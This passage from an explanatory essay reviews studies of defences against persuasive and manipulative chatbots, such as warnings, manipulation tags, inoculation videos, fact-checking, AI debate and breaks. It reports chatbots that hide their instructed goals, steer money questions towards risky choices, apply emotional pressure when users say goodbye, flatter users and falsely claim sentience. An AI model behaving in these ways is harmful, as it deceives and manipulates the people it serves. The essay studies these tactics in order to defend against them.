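Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also showed a third group the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. The chatbot's effect fell by about half, to 6.3 points. This group reported arguing against the chatbot more in their minds and wanted harsher penalties for the campaign behind it. Because a dishonest campaign would have a strong reason to hide its real instructions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

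A more general warning can be given without the campaign's cooperation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side. Across two experiments, the warning reduced the change in political attitudes by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). The second experiment used xAI's Grok 4.5 as the persuader, and also telling participants which side it would take had no detectable additional effect. A school or a phone maker could therefore give a useful warning without knowing what a particular chatbot was trying to do.

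The reductions were smaller in absolute terms, about 2 points in the first experiment and 3 in the second. Elsewhere, "sponsored" labels barely reduced a chatbot's ability to sell books, and warnings about flattery didn't clearly reduce its influence. Perhaps people can argue with a political claim they dislike but find nothing to argue with in flattery.

Warnings during the conversation may work even better. Smith and colleagues had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw tags on replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and could open an explanation. These participants moved 3.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared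 with 15.3 points for the rest.

The tags were accurate because they came from the manipulator's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. A real manipulator wouldn't share its plan, so the result is closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary product could achieve. Even with the tags, users showed no resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. The tags reduced people's trust in the chatbot more than their intention to follow its advice.

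None of this shows that a warning would persuade someone who already holds a belief strongly. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) argues that emotionally dependent users may struggle to recognise when to doubt a chatbot's reply. Someone who thinks there is a cover-up might treat the warning as part of it.

### Teaching the tricks in advance

The psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961 that people could build resistance to persuasion as they do to a disease, by first being exposed to a weakened form of it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies this idea to AI and describes a field experiment that showed 90-second videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users before the clips they had chosen. The videos gave weakened examples of techniques such as emotional language, false choices and scapegoating.

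A meta-analysis that Smith and colleagues used to plan their experiment found that inoculation and advance warnings increased resistance to persuasion by 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. That is a moderate effect, but the studies it covered predate today's chatbots. The most persuasive chatbots in experiments mostly used long lists of factual claims, which lessons about manipulative tactics such as scapegoating won't help people resist. Such lessons might help more against a companion chatbot that tries to make its user feel guilty.

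To stop people from handing over their judgement, training also has to teach them a skill they can use alone. Talking to a helpful AI may not be enough. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations made people believe misinformation less but didn't give them a lasting ability to judge claims for themselves.

### Checking claims and hearing the other side

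An automatic fact-checker could mark false claims while a chatbot was still talking. The technology largely exists, as the AI that rated claims for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* shows. There is no known trial of a live fact-checker against a persuasive chatbot, though, and its effect on persuasion might be small. If a chatbot makes 37 claims and 30% are false, removing the false ones leaves:

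37 × 0.7 ≈ 26 claims

True claims persuade people about as well as false ones, so much of a chatbot's persuasive effect would probably survive fact-checking. That is partly good, because people would at least be changing their minds for accurate reasons. But the chatbot could still list every fact about the tram line's cost and leave out its benefits. Fact-checking would also do little for a deluded user whose chatbot mostly offers praise.

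A second AI arguing the opposite side can supply what a persuasive AI leaves out. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology. Some then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements and people could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

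The debate helped, but 57.6% isn't much better than chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached 70.1% on a different set of claims. Debate is probably the defence best suited to arguments that are true but selective. It also leaves the decision to the user, which helps if the worry is that people will stop deciding for themselves.

Having a personal AI listen to the debate and pick the winner looks less promising. Carro and colleagues also used weaker AIs as judges, and most weren't clearly more accurate after the debates than before. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could have been chance.

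### Slowing down, stopping and asking someone

Making an AI write as slowly and briefly as a person reduced its persuasiveness to the level of coached debaters. A limit like this would reduce the influence of a single conversation. It would have less effect on an AI companion, whose influence over its user may depend more on affection and months of contact than on how fast it writes.

Breaks are more relevant to lasting influence, because most known delusions involving chatbots grew over weeks of heavy use. Stopping for a few days gives a new belief time to weaken and other people a chance to question it. But chatbots can make it hard to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment in which people kept chatting longer when the chatbot responded to their goodbye with emotional pressure, though not because they enjoyed it. Moore and colleagues found that conversations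 also tended to last longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. So the people who most need a break may be the least likely to take one. No known trial has tested whether break reminders help.

Consulting other people did little to help in the one direct test. In Carro and colleagues' study, groups of two to four people discussed the question after reading an AI debate, and their accuracy stayed at about 62%. Combining people's separate answers by majority vote gave 62.5%, hardly better than the 61.3% for individuals working alone.

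These were strangers who had all read the same debate. A friend who hasn't talked to the chatbot can offer more, because the friend may know physics or may have noticed that the user has stopped sleeping. That would probably help someone who believes he has overturned the theory of gravity more than any label would, provided the friend doesn't just ask the same chatbot.

### What a defence would cost

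AI persuasion can also correct false beliefs, and a defence that blocked all influence would block those corrections too. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, a conversation with an AI lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 10.9 points. The reduction was 9.1 points when people knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. That difference could have been due to chance. The researchers put the probability that the AI kept at least half its effect at 97% or more. The effect also wasn't detectably weaker when the AI wrote about half as much.

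This suggests that openness and shorter replies could limit harmful persuasion without destroying the useful kind. But the experiment could have missed a moderate loss, and Orchinik and Rand haven't tested their warning on beneficial persuasion. Requiring the AI to be accurate has a better record. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, it greatly weakened arguments for conspiracy theories and hardly affected arguments against them. However, only whoever controls the chatbot can impose this requirement.

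The warden's cost is easier to estimate. It cut manipulative advisers' success by 35.0 percentage points and honest advisers' success by 8.6. If *x* is the share of advisers who are manipulative, and following bad advice is as costly as rejecting good advice, the benefit equals the cost when:

35.0*x* = 8.6(1 − *x*)

*x* ≈ 20%

Half the advisers in the trial were manipulative, so the warden was well worth having there. If only one adviser in a hundred were manipulative, the warden would do more harm than good on these assumptions. If following bad advice were ten times as harmful as rejecting good advice, the warden would do more good than harm once more than about 2.4% of advisers were manipulative. A filter like this therefore makes more sense for conversations with salespeople, political campaigns and strangers asking for money than for questions about recipes.
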